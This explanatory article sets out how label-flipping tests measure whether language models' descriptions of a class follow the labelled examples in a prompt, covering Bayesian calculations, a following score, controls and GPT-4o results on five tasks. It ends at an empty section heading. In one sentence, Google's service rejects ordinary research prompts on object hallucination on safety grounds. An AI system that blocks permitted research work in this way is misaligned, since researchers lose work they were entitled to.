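# Label-Flipping Tests: Do Language Models Follow the Labels They Are Given When They Describe a Class?

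## Asking a model to describe a class from labelled examples

A label-flipping test checks whether a language model's description of a group of texts depends on the examples in its prompt. An experimenter shows the model examples marked positive or negative, asks what characterises the positive ones, then swaps all the labels and asks again. If the first description came from the examples, the second should be roughly its reverse. In several experiments, many of them with models from 2024, the description hardly changed.

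Suppose a prompt contains the six labelled hotel reviews below, which are made up, and asks what makes a review likely to be truthful, meaning that its writer stayed at the hotel. A second prompt is identical except for the labels.

| Review | Label in the first prompt | Label in the second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth floor, back of the building, so very quiet. The bathroom is small but the shower is strong. | truthful | fake |
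| Great location, two blocks from the train. Parking was $42 a night (use the garage on the corner). | truthful | fake |
| We had two windows on the river side. The front desk was helpful with our bags. | truthful | fake |
| My husband and I came for our anniversary and it was the most romantic vacation ever! | fake | truthful |
| I am in Chicago on business all the time and this is the finest luxury hotel I know! | fake | truthful |
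| My family adored it. The spa was heavenly, the whole experience was perfect, and I will be back! | fake | truthful |

With the first set of labels, a sensible answer is that truthful reviews give concrete details of the room and its surroundings, while fake ones dwell on the writer, the occasion and how wonderful everything was. With the second set, the model might answer in one of two ways. It might write that truthful reviews focus on the writer and the occasion and rely on superlatives, which describes the prompt correctly but is a poor guide to real hotel reviews. Or it might again write that truthful reviews give concrete details, such as the floor and the size of the bathroom. Every review in the second prompt that fits this description is labelled "fake", so the description must come from the model's background knowledge rather than the labels. The first prompt can't reveal this,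 because its labelled examples and the model's background knowledge lead to the same answer.

The made-up reviews are modelled on a real difference between truthful and fake reviews. For *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) collected 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of popular Chicago hotels and paid online workers a dollar per review to write 400 fakes. They told the workers to imagine that they worked in the hotel's marketing department and that their boss wanted a fake review. The best classifier trained on the wording reached nearly 90 per cent accuracy. "Floor", "bathroom", "small" and "location" pointed to a truthful review; "husband", "vacation", "luxury" and "I" pointed to a fake. Three students who judged a sample got between 53 and 62 per cent right, not much better than guessing. So the wording contains a pattern that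 a description could capture, but people do not reliably notice it unaided.

In *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, Liu, Yu and He (2024) ask models to describe a class from thirty labelled hotel reviews per prompt. They address the model as a professional hotel review analyst, list truthful and deceptive reviews under separate headings, and ask for hypotheses about what makes a review more likely to be truthful. Each labelled example in such a prompt is a *demonstration*. The sentence the model returns is a *class description*, which states in ordinary language what sets the positive examples apart. Some papers call it a hypothesis or a principle, or a rubric when it is used for grading.

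### Demonstrations and priors

Training a language model adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In *in-context learning*, the model uses examples in the prompt to perform a task, without any change to its parameters. It retains nothing from those examples once the prompt is gone.

The model does not come to the prompt empty, though. It has already processed an enormous amount of text, and anyone can ask it what truthful hotel reviews are like without showing it a single one. What it would write then is its *prior* about the class. (The word comes from Bayesian statistics, where a prior is a probability that someone holds before seeing the evidence. The usage here is looser.)

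When the labels mean something like "better" and "worse", the relevant prior is the model's *prior notion of quality*, which is what it would list as the marks of a helpful answer or a funny joke before seeing which ones people picked. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) built three small artificial datasets around this idea. In the first, truthful, helpful and polite answers are preferred to their opposites, as nearly any model would prefer them. The second contains the same pairs with the preferences reversed. In the third, cats are preferred to dogs, green to blue and lemon ice cream to raspberry, because they expected a model to have no particular leaning on these choices.

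How would a prior get into an answer when the demonstrations are right there? Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separate two things that a model can do with demonstrations. In *task recognition*, the model detects from a run of film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" that the task is judging sentiment, and then applies what it already has. In *task learning*, it works out a mapping from the pairs themselves. They define pure recognition by an equation, which in words runs:

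p(answer | new text, pairs) = p(answer | new text, texts, labels)

The left side of the equation pairs each text with its label, while the right side lists the texts and labels separately, without recording which label belonged to which text. Flipping the labels in the hotel prompt changes only this pairing, because the reviews stay the same and there are still three labels of each kind. Pan and colleagues wrote their equation for predicted labels, but it extends easily enough to descriptions. Nothing in the flip would lead a model that relied on recognition alone to write a different description.

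### Describing a class and classifying an item

To classify, the model reads a seventh review and outputs "truthful" or "fake". To describe the class, it has to write something that another reader could use to label the seventh review. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for this kind of task, provides notation for the difference. A text x contains features z, such as whether it mentions a floor number or a husband, and a rule f maps those features to the label y, so y = f(z). A classifier only needs to get y right, while a description has to put z into words and state how z determines y. A model could in principle do one and fail at the other, so findings about flipped labels in classification may not hold for descriptions.

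The literature has no settled term for writing these descriptions. Liu, Yu and He call it inductive reasoning. *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025), a survey that follows the philosopher Charles Peirce, calls it abduction and uses "induction" for testing the explanation afterwards against new observations.

Measuring a description's accuracy also requires a *scorer*, a model or person that applies the description to new items. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, treat each description as a claim that is true or false of a single text. For example, "mentions family" is true of "My daughter loves me" and false of "I'm going to school". They measure validity as how much more often the claim holds in one collection than in the other. They score relevance separately, because a valid description may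 not answer the question. If the collections are high-scoring and low-scoring essays and the question is about style, "achieves higher scores" is valid but irrelevant. A description that merely repeats the prior will nearly always be relevant and will sound right, but it may not hold in the data.

### What people use class descriptions for

The most ambitious use is in science. In *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) have models propose hypotheses from labelled examples. The tasks in *HypoBench* include explaining which of two tweets will spread further and which papers will gather citations. Zhong and colleagues assembled 675 problems that involve comparing two collections of text, such as first-class and economy airline reviews, or doctors' notes on patients with and without pneumonia. In their running example, doctors want to use patients'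 own reports on drug A and drug B to learn how the side effects differ.

Suppose the model answers that patients on drug A mention drowsiness more often. If that answer is based on the reports, the doctors have learned something about these patients. But the model may instead have drawn on its training data about similar drugs. The doctors could then mistake general knowledge for a finding, and they would still not know about anything unusual in the reports.

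Prior knowledge can be useful for proposing hypotheses. *Large Language Models are Zero Shot Hypothesis Proposers* (2023) includes a prompt for generating hypotheses from existing knowledge and a background passage, with no examples. A researcher who uses that prompt knows where the hypotheses come from. But if a model draws the same hypothesis from prior knowledge when it is given a dataset, people who use the hypothesis later will take the dataset as evidence for it.

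This problem is especially awkward for summaries of human preferences. AI companies train models on large sets of comparisons in which a rater picked the better of two answers. Each comparison records the choice but not the reason, as Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. Findeis and colleagues therefore have a model propose principles that would explain the choices. One purpose is to catch raters' biases, such as a taste for assertive answers over true ones. But a model that relies on a prior notion of quality would leave such biases out. If it writes "raters prefer accurate and helpful answers" regardless of the data, it makes the dataset look sound when it may not be. Clifford and colleagues warn that even a list of principles that does reflect the data is "easy to overread", since it doesn't specify how to weigh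 one principle against another.

Grading rubrics are written from similar material. A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring answers. A model usually does the scoring, and the scores can then be used to train another model. *SibylSense* (2026) uses a prompt that gives a model pairs of chosen and rejected answers and tells it to list the differences that recur across all the pairs, restated so that they apply to new questions. One variant in *OpenRubrics* (2025) uses a list of answers ranked from best to worst. If the raters preferred short, blunt answers but the rubric rewards thoroughness and warmth, training will push the next model towards the rubric-writer's preferences, even though the rubric is supposed to represent the raters' preferences. Developers of these methods know about this risk. *CDRRM* (2026) first has a model profile the chosen and rejected answers, then builds the rubric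 from the contrast between them, partly to remove redundant criteria "induced by the model's inherent priors".

The last use is repairing prompts. Someone shows a second model the inputs on which a prompt failed and asks what went wrong and how to reword the instructions. *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?* (2024) uses errors that never happened to examine whether the feedback depends on the failures at all. *Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization* (2026) adds successes that resemble the failures, so that the second model can look for what separates them. The risk is that the second model gives stock advice, such as "Read the question carefully and check each condition", which would suit almost any failing prompt. An engineer who mistakes this for a diagnosis will fix something that wasn't broken.

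### Other ways to change the labels

A flip is one of several manipulations, and experimenters often run a few of them side by side.

The simplest comparison is with a prompt that leaves out the labelled examples, so the model describes the class from its prior alone. For this condition, Liu, Yu and He ask the model about patterns in "common truthful reviews" instead of patterns in the reviews provided. But if the two descriptions match, we can't tell whether the model disregarded the reviews or the reviews happen to support its prior.

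Showing the model only one class tests whether it uses the contrast between classes. Given three truthful reviews, it can report what they share, which might only be that they are short and about hotels, but it cannot find out how they differ from fake ones. Given only fake reviews, it has to describe truthful ones without any examples, either by negating its description of the fakes or by relying on its prior.

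Random labels destroy the pattern, so the model should find little or nothing that separates the classes. If it still gives a confident and familiar description of truthful reviews, that description must come from something other than the labels. The method works badly in small prompts. In the hotel example, shuffling the six labels can place the three "truthful" ones in twenty ways: one is the original, one is the full flip, nine keep two of the three in place and nine keep one. Every shuffle is therefore closer to either the original labelling or the full flip. With thirty demonstrations, the imbalance is usually slight.

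Flipping labels changes which label goes with which class but keeps the pattern equally consistent. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) distinguishes this from random labelling in classification. Under random labels the experimenter still counts the original answer as correct, whereas under flipped labels the model is supposed to infer the new relationship. Flipping is therefore the more demanding test, because the model has to give a specific different answer. There is only one way to flip two labels, but with three the experimenter has to choose a rotation, as in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), where "entailment" becomes "neutral", "neutral" becomes "contradiction" and "contradiction" becomes "entailment".

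If the reviews have neutral labels, such as Group A and Group B, and the prompt doesn't mention truth or fakery, the model has no prior knowledge about Group A to rely on. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) used neutral labels in an early version of the task, asking the model to complete a sentence that began "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". *Variable names provide priors* (2026) applies the same idea to numbers, comparing a model's numerical predictions under the original variable names, the same names swapped, and anonymous ones.

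A neutral prompt is hard to write. Pan and colleagues found that even the label "0" has a negative connotation, so they randomly reassigned symbols to classes for every prompt. Information elsewhere in the prompt can also let the model fall back on its prior. Zhong and colleagues name their collections Corpus A and Corpus B, but their prompts also explain how each corpus came about, because without that context the model can't propose anything relevant.

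Neutral labels are most informative when combined with a flip. Suppose a model's description reverses when Group A and Group B swap places, but stays the same when "truthful" and "fake" do. Then the model can detect the contrast in the reviews, and the meaning of the words "truthful" and "fake" keeps the description from reversing. If the description reverses in neither case, the model may be unable to find the pattern, so its failure to follow flipped labels is weak evidence of a strong prior.

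## What should change when the labels are swapped, and how to measure it

Under the *reversal standard*, swapping the labels in a prompt should reverse any description grounded in the examples, because only the labels show which class is which.

The standard is based on how a good learner would behave. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) describe an idealised learner and test how closely language models resemble it. This learner uses the labels, and with enough data it adopts whatever relation they show, even one that contradicts its starting belief. It also gives each example the same weight regardless of its position in the prompt.

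A reversed description keeps the same contrast and only swaps which class each side describes. For the hotel reviews, the contrast is between concrete details and enthusiasm. A model that answers the flipped prompt with "truthful reviews are shorter" has changed its description but hasn't reversed it.

Labels can also affect a model's decisions when the examples contain no contrast between classes to reverse. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which models received three past cases along with a new application, and only the labels on the past cases were changed, from "deny" to "approve". Approvals rose in every model tested. But all three cases carried the same label, so there was no such contrast for the models to describe.

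### When keeping the old description is reasonable

Someone with good grounds for a belief about hotel reviews shouldn't necessarily abandon it because of thirty labels. Bayes' rule tells us how much evidence it should take. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses the odds form of the rule as its benchmark for a rational agent:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

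The odds here compare the original pattern, in which concrete details mark truthful reviews, with the reversed pattern, in which they mark fake ones. The prior odds are how many times more probable the original pattern seemed than the reversed one before anyone saw the labels. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the labels in the prompt are under one pattern than under the other.

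Suppose that the pattern, whichever way it runs, gives the right answer for 65 per cent of reviews, which is roughly the accuracy that Liu, Yu and He measured for single descriptions of funny Reddit posts. A prompt contains thirty demonstrations with flipped labels. Twenty fit the reversed pattern and ten don't. Each demonstration that fits has probability 0.65 under the reversed pattern and 0.35 under the original one, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the reversed pattern by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. Each one that doesn't fit divides the odds by the same number. Ten of the fits cancel against the ten misfits, which leaves ten:

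(0.65 / 0.35)^10 ≈ 490

A reader who started at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the original pattern still favours it by about 2 to 1 after seeing evidence of 490 to 1 against it, and is right to keep the old description.

This defence works only for weak patterns. The table shows the same calculation for patterns that are right more often, always with thirty demonstrations and the same starting odds.

| Pattern is right for | Fit the reversed pattern / don't | Evidence for the reversed pattern | Result, starting from 1,000 to 1 for the original |
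|---|---|---|---|
| 65% of reviews | 20 / 10 | 490 to 1 | 2 to 1 for the original |
| 80% of reviews | 24 / 6 | 69 billion to 1 | 69 million to 1 for the reversed |
| 95% of reviews | 28 / 2 | about 2 × 10^33 to 1 | about 2 × 10^30 to 1 for the reversed |

The evidence in the last row outweighs any ordinary prior, and even the first row is close. If one more review had fitted the reversed pattern, making the split 21 to 9, the evidence would have been about 1,700 to 1, enough to outweigh the prior for the old description. Sixty demonstrations in the same proportions as the first row would give 490 squared, or roughly 240,000 to 1.

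There is also reason to think that 490 to 1 is too low for the hotel reviews, because it measures the evidence about a single sentence-long pattern and the reviews differ in many ways at once. Ott and colleagues' classifier, which used all the wording, was right nearly 90 per cent of the time, though it learned from hundreds of labelled reviews and the model's prompt has only thirty. Still, a model that already associates "floor" with real guests and "husband" with invented ones can check several such associations against the same thirty labels, and after a flip most of them will contradict those labels.

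Even when the old description remains more likely after the flip, confidence in it should be much lower. Under the original labels, the same thirty reviews would have raised the odds in its favor from 1,000:1 to nearly 500,000:1. With the labels flipped, the odds fall to 2:1. A reader could reasonably write the same sentence in both cases, so the sentence alone would not show the drop in confidence.

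In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish what a model predicts about coin tosses from the *weight* of the prediction, meaning how many new observations it is worth. To measure the weight, they give a model 64 tosses, add 16 more and see how far its prediction moves. For an ideal observer, the first 64 tosses should count as 64. Across nine open-weight models, they counted as 20 to 53 when the prompt listed every toss and 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. The largest models did no better than the smallest. When the models first wrote out the counts as part of their reasoning, the 64 tosses counted as 58 to 67 in both formats. Having a model tally how many reviews under each label mention concrete details before it describes the class might therefore help, though coin tosses are a much cleaner problem than hotel reviews.

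#### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the pattern fails equally often on truthful and fake reviews. If concrete details instead appear in 90 per cent of truthful reviews and 60 per cent of fakes, the pattern is still right 65 per cent of the time overall. But a review without details is now much stronger evidence than a review with them, because truthful reviews so rarely lack them. Suppose we flip the labels on fifteen truthful reviews, fourteen of them with details, and fifteen fakes, nine of them with details. Twenty reviews fit the reversed pattern and ten don't, as before, but the evidence for the reversed pattern is now 7,776 to 1, which outweighs the prior of 1,000 to 1.

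It also treats the demonstrations as independent. If one person wrote five of the fakes, those five share that person's habits and shouldn't count as five separate pieces of evidence. Language models seem to apply a similar discount. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) fit the odds form of Bayes' rule to the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, as the number of examples in its prompt grows. Like the calculation above, their formula lowers the likelihood of a claim by a fixed factor for every label that doesn't match it. But the total evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples, as that number raised to a power below one. The formula predicted the model's answers closely, including in a task with flipped sentiment labels, where the model needed far more examples to change its answers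 than in most of the other tasks. With a power of 0.7, for example, thirty demonstrations would count as about eleven, and the 490 to 1 would shrink to about 9 to 1.

Models can also overreact to evidence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the results of biology experiments one at a time and asked after each how probable a hypothesis was. The models changed their estimates by more than the results justified. So we can use Bayes' rule to work out what a reasonable reader would do with flipped labels, but it is a poor guide to what a given model will do.

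Another weakness of the independence assumption is that it allows for scattered mistakes in the labels but not for one mistake that affects all of them. This matters for flips because an experimenter who flips the labels produces exactly what a clerk would produce by mixing up two columns of a spreadsheet. A reader of the flipped prompt therefore has two explanations to consider: details really mark fake reviews, or they mark truthful ones and somebody has swapped the labels. A strong pattern makes the reversal easier to see, but both explanations predict the labels equally well, so no number of demonstrations can decide between them. Suppose the reader thinks the chance of a mix-up is one in a thousand and the chance that real guests write like paid fakers is one in a million. After any number of flipped demonstrations, a mix-up remains a thousand times more probable.

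### What the request asks for

Whether the model should consider that the labels might be mixed up depends on the question. "Describe truthful reviews" is about truthful reviews in general, so the model can use what it already knows and treat surprising labels as mistakes. "Describe the group marked A here" is only about the reviews in the prompt, and those labels can't be wrong because group A is whatever the experimenter marked A.

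In their hotel-review prompt, Liu, Yu and He ask for both patterns that occur "across the provided reviews", which is about the prompt, and hypotheses that are "useful for predicting whether a review is truthful", which is about the world. With correct labels, one description can satisfy both requests. With flipped labels, a description that fits the provided reviews would mislead anyone trying to identify real guests, while a description that identifies them correctly would contradict the labels. A model that gives the same description as it did with correct labels therefore follows only the second instruction.

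The chest X-ray prompt shows the problem more clearly. It tells the model to act as a professional radiologist and asks for patterns that help predict whether a patient has pneumonia. After a flip, the clear lungs are labeled as pneumonia. A real radiologist who received such a batch would tell somebody that the labels were swapped rather than write a new account of pneumonia. The model had no good way to do that, because the prompt told it to return only a numbered list of hypotheses. An unchanged list could come from a model that ignored the labels or from one that noticed the swap and corrected for it.

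This defence is weaker for some labels. "Pneumonia" and "truthful" refer to facts that the labeller can get wrong, whereas "the answer that the rater preferred" refers to the rater's own choice. Someone can still record that choice wrongly, but preferring rude answers isn't an error in the way that calling a healthy lung diseased is.

The calculation also comes out differently when the question is about Group A, because the prior odds are about 1 to 1. Evidence of 490 to 1 is then decisive, so even the 65 per cent pattern should produce a description that reverses when the labels are swapped.

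### The following score

To compare many prompts, an experimenter needs a number. Suppose a scorer applies each description to new reviews, half of them truthful and half fake, which appeared in no prompt. Let *a* be the accuracy of the descriptions written from the original demonstrations, and *b* the accuracy of those written from the flipped ones. Both measure agreement with the *original* labels of the new reviews. The following score is then

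(a − b) / (2a − 1)

If the flip changes nothing, b equals a and the score is 0. If the description becomes its exact opposite, the scorer now gets wrong every review it got right before, and vice versa. Then b is 1 − a, the numerator is 2a − 1, and the score is 1.

Suppose the original descriptions are right 80 per cent of the time and the flipped ones 70 per cent. Accuracy fell by 10 points, and a complete reversal would have lowered it by 60, to 20 per cent, so the score is 10/60, or about 0.17. The score depends on the original accuracy as well as the size of the drop. If the original accuracy had been 60 per cent, the same 10-point drop would have been half of a complete reversal, and the score would have been 0.5.

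When a is close to 50 per cent, the score becomes unstable because its denominator is close to zero. If a is 52 per cent and b is 51, the score is 0.25. But with 500 test reviews, an accuracy of about 50 per cent can easily be off by two points through chance. If b had come out at 53, the score would be −0.25, and at 49 it would be 0.75. In the first example, the same two-point errors would only move the score between 0.13 and 0.20. If a is exactly 50 per cent, the score is undefined, which is reasonable because a description that can't tell the classes apart has no direction to reverse.

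An experimenter can guard against this by first checking that the original description works. Zhong and colleagues provide a suitable test. Their validity measure, V, subtracts one collection's share of matching texts from the other's, so it changes sign when the collections swap places. Their system discards a claim unless the difference is clear enough to have a p-value of at most 0.001. With balanced classes, accuracy is simply (1 + V)/2, and the following score can be rewritten as

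(1 − V_b / V_a) / 2

where V_a and V_b are the validities of the two descriptions on the original labels. If V_a isn't clearly above zero, nobody should calculate the score.

A score near the middle can have more than one cause. Any set of flipped descriptions with an accuracy of 50 per cent scores exactly 0.5, whatever a is. Half of the descriptions may have reversed completely while the other half stayed the same, or all of them may have switched to something irrelevant, such as the length of the review. The only way to tell is to read the descriptions and check the accuracy of each one separately.

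The wording of a description can change a good deal even when the following score is low. Liu, Yu and He also track individual items, using two rates. The *adverse correction rate* is the share of initially right items that become wrong after the flip, and the *beneficial correction rate* is the share of initially wrong items that become right. Both rates are 100 per cent for a complete reversal and zero for an identical description. Suppose the original description is right 70 per cent of the time, and the flipped prompt produces an unrelated one that is just as accurate for the original classes. The following score is 0, yet 30 per cent of the items that were right are now wrong.

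A complete reversal can also score below 1, because ordinary sentences rarely have exact opposites. Say that concrete details appear in 60 per cent of truthful reviews and 10 per cent of fakes, while superlatives appear in 40 per cent of fakes and 10 per cent of truthful reviews. A description based on details is right 75 per cent of the time. After a flip, a model that follows the labels perfectly might write that the "truthful" reviews use superlatives, which agrees with the original labels 35 per cent of the time and gives a score of 0.8. It therefore helps to run the same flip with neutral labels to see how high the score goes when no prior conflicts with them.

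The score also depends on which descriptions go into it, and averaging over all of them is fairer than using the best one. Liu, Yu and He have the model write five descriptions at a time, and they report both the best one and the average. After a flip, the best description is the one that agrees most with the original labels, so it is the one that reversed least. Suppose the original descriptions are right 70 per cent of the time, and that four of the five written after the flip drop to 30 per cent while the fifth stays at 70. The average then gives a score of 0.8, and the best gives 0.

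The conclusion can depend on the choice of measure. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* studies classification with small models, and its central measure, a "semantic override rate", was exactly zero with flipped labels. The formula counts a prediction only if it matches both the true label and the flipped one, which always differ, so the rate would be zero for any model. The paper's accuracies are more informative. For sentences from film reviews, Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the true labels 92.5 per cent of the time after normal demonstrations and 47.4 per cent after flipped ones, a following score of 0.53. The eight flipped demonstrations in the prompt had a large effect, although the model was far from reliably reversing its answers.

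### Controls

A following score near zero has several possible explanations besides a strong prior. Each of the controls below rules one of them out.

| Control | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| A parallel set of prompts with neutral labels | Blaming the prior when the model can't find the pattern at all |
| A statement that the labels are correct for this task | Treating a sensible correction of "wrong" labels as a failure to use them |
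| Both orders of the two groups | Mistaking an effect of position for an effect of the labels |
| Repeated sampling | Drawing a conclusion from one unusual set of demonstrations or one unusual answer |
| A baseline without demonstrations | Attributing a description to the prior without knowing what the prior is |
| A scorer that doesn't know the task | Blaming the model that wrote the description for the beliefs of the scorer |

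Neutral labels remove the prior's preference for one direction. When Kossen and colleagues replaced "negative" and "positive" with A and B, the models of 2023 learned the pairing about equally well in both directions. But neutral labels also remove context. Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of missing context with problems in which, for example, one collection was about sport and in English, and the other was about art and in French. Without a stated goal, a model tends to pick out the difference in language. Stating the goal, "understand how the topics differ", made their system right 12 per cent more often. For hotel reviews, an experimenter could similarly ask how the groups differ in what the writers mention, without bringing up whether the reviews are genuine or fake.

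The statement about the labels has to be the same in the original and the flipped prompt, for example "The labels below are correct for this task, even where they seem surprising." If the flipped prompt said "the labels are inverted", a model could negate its prior without reading any reviews and still get a high following score. Kossen and colleagues tried such announcements in classification, for instance telling the model that negative meant positive and positive meant negative. The announcements helped when the prompt contained few examples and made no difference once there were many.

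Group order is easy to overlook because a flip can change it by accident. When a prompt lists the truthful reviews under one heading and then the deceptive ones under another, an experimenter can flip the labels by moving the reviews, which puts the fake ones first, or by renaming the headings, which puts the word "deceptive" first. The safe course is to run both labellings in both orders, which makes four prompts.

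The order of the evidence affects models' predictions, although under Bayes' rule it shouldn't. When Kossen and colleagues reversed the labels halfway through a prompt, the predictions leaned towards the later labels. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports the opposite tendency in simulated court cases, where models discounted weak later evidence that contradicted stronger earlier evidence. Instructing the models to follow Bayes' rule didn't eliminate this tendency. Because the bias can run in either direction, we can't correct for it by assuming which way it runs.

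Repeated sampling deals with two kinds of luck, the first of which is in the choice of demonstrations. If a pattern is right 65 per cent of the time, about three in four sets of thirty reviews will have between 17 and 22 that fit it. With 17, the evidence against the old description is only 12 to 1, while with 22 it is about 5,800 to 1. A reader with the same prior should keep the old description in the first case and drop it in the second.

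The other kind of luck is in the model's answer. At posterior odds of 2 to 1, a model that wrote descriptions in proportion to their probability would reverse about one time in three, while one that always returned its most probable description would never reverse, and the flip would seem to have had no effect. Liu, Yu and He averaged their main results over three random seeds, but they set the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, to almost zero, and this can hide a large loss of confidence.

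A single attempt can miss even an obvious difference. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) planted a personality in one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and had another model describe how its answers differed from those of an unaltered copy. They did this four times for each of 36 personalities, with fresh samples, and tried 35 different sets of questions each time. In every run, at least one set revealed the planted personality, but on average only 65 per cent of the sets did, so an experimenter using just one would have missed it about a third of the time.

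A baseline without demonstrations shows how a model answers before it sees any evidence. Igoe and colleagues ask for a probability at this point to measure how much of a later answer is due to the evidence. In a label-flipping test, the baseline can also show whether a model used the reviews but not their labels. This has happened if the description is the same under both labellings but differs from the one the model writes with no reviews. The model may have picked out features of the texts and sorted them according to its prior associations. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* also includes a condition with unlabelled past cases. A similar condition would separate the effect of the texts from the effect of their labels in descriptions too.

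The scorer needs as much care as the prompt. In their main tests, Liu, Yu and He give the scorer a list of "truthful review patterns" and a new review, and ask whether the review is truthful. The scorer may ignore the list and rely on its own judgement. Suppose the original descriptions are right 80 per cent of the time and the flipped ones are completely reversed, so that b should be 20 per cent. If the scorer ignores the description for half of the reviews, and its own judgement is also right 80 per cent of the time, b comes out at 50 per cent. The following score then falls from 1 to 0.5, even though the model that wrote the descriptions followed the flipped labels fully.

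They also tried a prompt that leaves out the task and asks only whether a text matches a given pattern, but they report its results for descriptions written with and without demonstrations, not for flipped ones. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (2023) uses a similar prompt, which gives a property and a text and asks for a yes or a no. The description in such a prompt must not name the class, so "Truthful reviews mention the floor" has to become "mentions the floor". It must also make sense for one text at a time. When *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* had GPT-3 complete a sentence comparing two groups, a typical answer described both at once. A scorer can't check a claim about a whole group against a single sentence, so the paper blocked the word "group" from the model's output and stopped it at the first comma or full stop. Even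 when the prompt leaves out the task, a scorer may still fail to apply a description that conflicts with its priors, so the experimenter should test it on descriptions whose correct application is already known.

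## Five real-world tasks: descriptions that barely moved

In December 2024, Liu, Yu and He reported the most direct test so far of whether class descriptions follow the labels. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write descriptions from thirty demonstrations for each of five tasks, with the original labels and with all the labels flipped, and compared the descriptions' accuracy. If the descriptions had reversed completely, their average accuracy would have fallen from about 63 per cent to about 37. Instead, it fell to 60 per cent with one prompt format and to 62 with the other.

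### The tasks and the prompt

| Task | What the model describes | Source of the items | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object hallucination | Questions about an image that lead a model to claim an object is there when it isn't | 437 image-question pairs on which GPT-4o made this mistake and 437 on which it didn't | 374 |
| Unhealthy comments | Comments that make an online conversation worse | The longest 1,000 unhealthy and 1,000 healthy comments from a collection labelled by experts | 800 |
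| Funny Reddit posts | Jokes that readers find funny | The forum r/Jokes, without duplicates | 308 |
| Truthful hotel reviews | Reviews by people who stayed at the hotel | 800 genuine and 800 invented reviews of 20 Chicago hotels | 500 |
| Pneumonia | Chest X-rays of patients with pneumonia | PneumoniaMNIST, a public set of images | 468 |

Each task has equal numbers of positive and negative items, so random guessing would be right half the time. In the hallucination task, GPT-4o was describing its own mistakes, although the prompt refers only to "a model".

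Every prompt first describes the task and what a hypothesis should contain, then lists the positive demonstrations followed by the negative ones, and ends with a request for a numbered list of five hypotheses. Liu, Yu and He wrote the hallucination prompt by hand and had a language model adapt it to the other tasks. The prompt for jokes uses the word "funny" seven times, but only once as a label, in the heading over the funny posts. A flip changes which posts appear under that heading and under "Unfunny posts", but it doesn't change the other six mentions, which are part of the instructions on what to look for.

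The labels may have been harder to use in the two tasks with images. In the prompts that Liu, Yu and He printed in 2024, the images have no headings. One sentence gives the number range for the pneumonia images and the range for the others, and the model has to match those ranges to a sequence of thirty pictures. The version published in November 2025 at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, shows headings instead but reports the same accuracies.

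### Three ways of using the data

Liu, Yu and He generated descriptions by three methods. The simplest puts thirty demonstrations into one prompt and collects the five descriptions the model returns.

The second, iterative refinement, starts from those five descriptions. A scorer applies them to a separate validation set. The model then receives the demonstrations and the descriptions ranked by accuracy, and tries to write better descriptions. This cycle runs three times.

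The third method, Zhou and colleagues' HypoGeniC, uses fifty demonstrations. The model writes its first descriptions from ten of them, and HypoGeniC tests the best ones on further examples. When it has collected two errors from each class, the model writes a new description from those errors. HypoGeniC keeps the five highest-scoring descriptions.

Each method also ran without demonstrations. The table gives the average accuracy of a single description across the five descriptions in each set and the five tasks.

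| Method | Without demonstrations | With correctly labelled demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 62.12% | 62.72% |
| Iterative refinement | 66.76% | 66.68% |
| HypoGeniC | 63.76% | 63.04% |

Showing the model labelled examples made almost no difference. Even "without demonstrations", however, the refinement prompt included a ranking based on 100 to 400 labelled validation items, depending on the task, and this ranking raised accuracy by more than four points. So the labels helped in choosing among descriptions the model had already written, but hardly helped in writing them. Experiments with invented admission rules, by contrast, have found that data improve the descriptions themselves.

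The averages also hide some differences between tasks. With one prompt, demonstrations raised accuracy for unhealthy comments from 63.2 to 66.9 per cent and lowered it for X-rays from 72.4 to 69.7 per cent. Both changes are larger than the variation between the three random seeds, so the demonstrations had some effect on what GPT-4o wrote, but they did not reliably improve it.

Some pairs of descriptions in the paper are nearly identical. With and without demonstrations, GPT-4o wrote that truthful hotel reviews often mention both good and bad aspects of the stay. For unhealthy comments, it named personal attacks both times. But for jokes, it proposed surprise twists without demonstrations and wordplay with them, and for X-rays it named two different signs of disease. Two descriptions can be equally accurate but differ in content, which is one reason to flip the labels as well as remove the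 demonstrations. If a new description comes from the labels, flipping them should reverse it.

Liu, Yu and He got similar results from two other 2024 models when they ran the one-prompt method with and without demonstrations. Qwen2-VL-72B, an open-weight model, averaged 58.16 per cent without demonstrations and 57.64 with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 59.08 per cent without them and 59.20 with them, over only four tasks because Google's service rejected the hallucination prompts on safety grounds. The label-flipping results come from GPT-4o alone, with the one-prompt method.

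### What the flip changed

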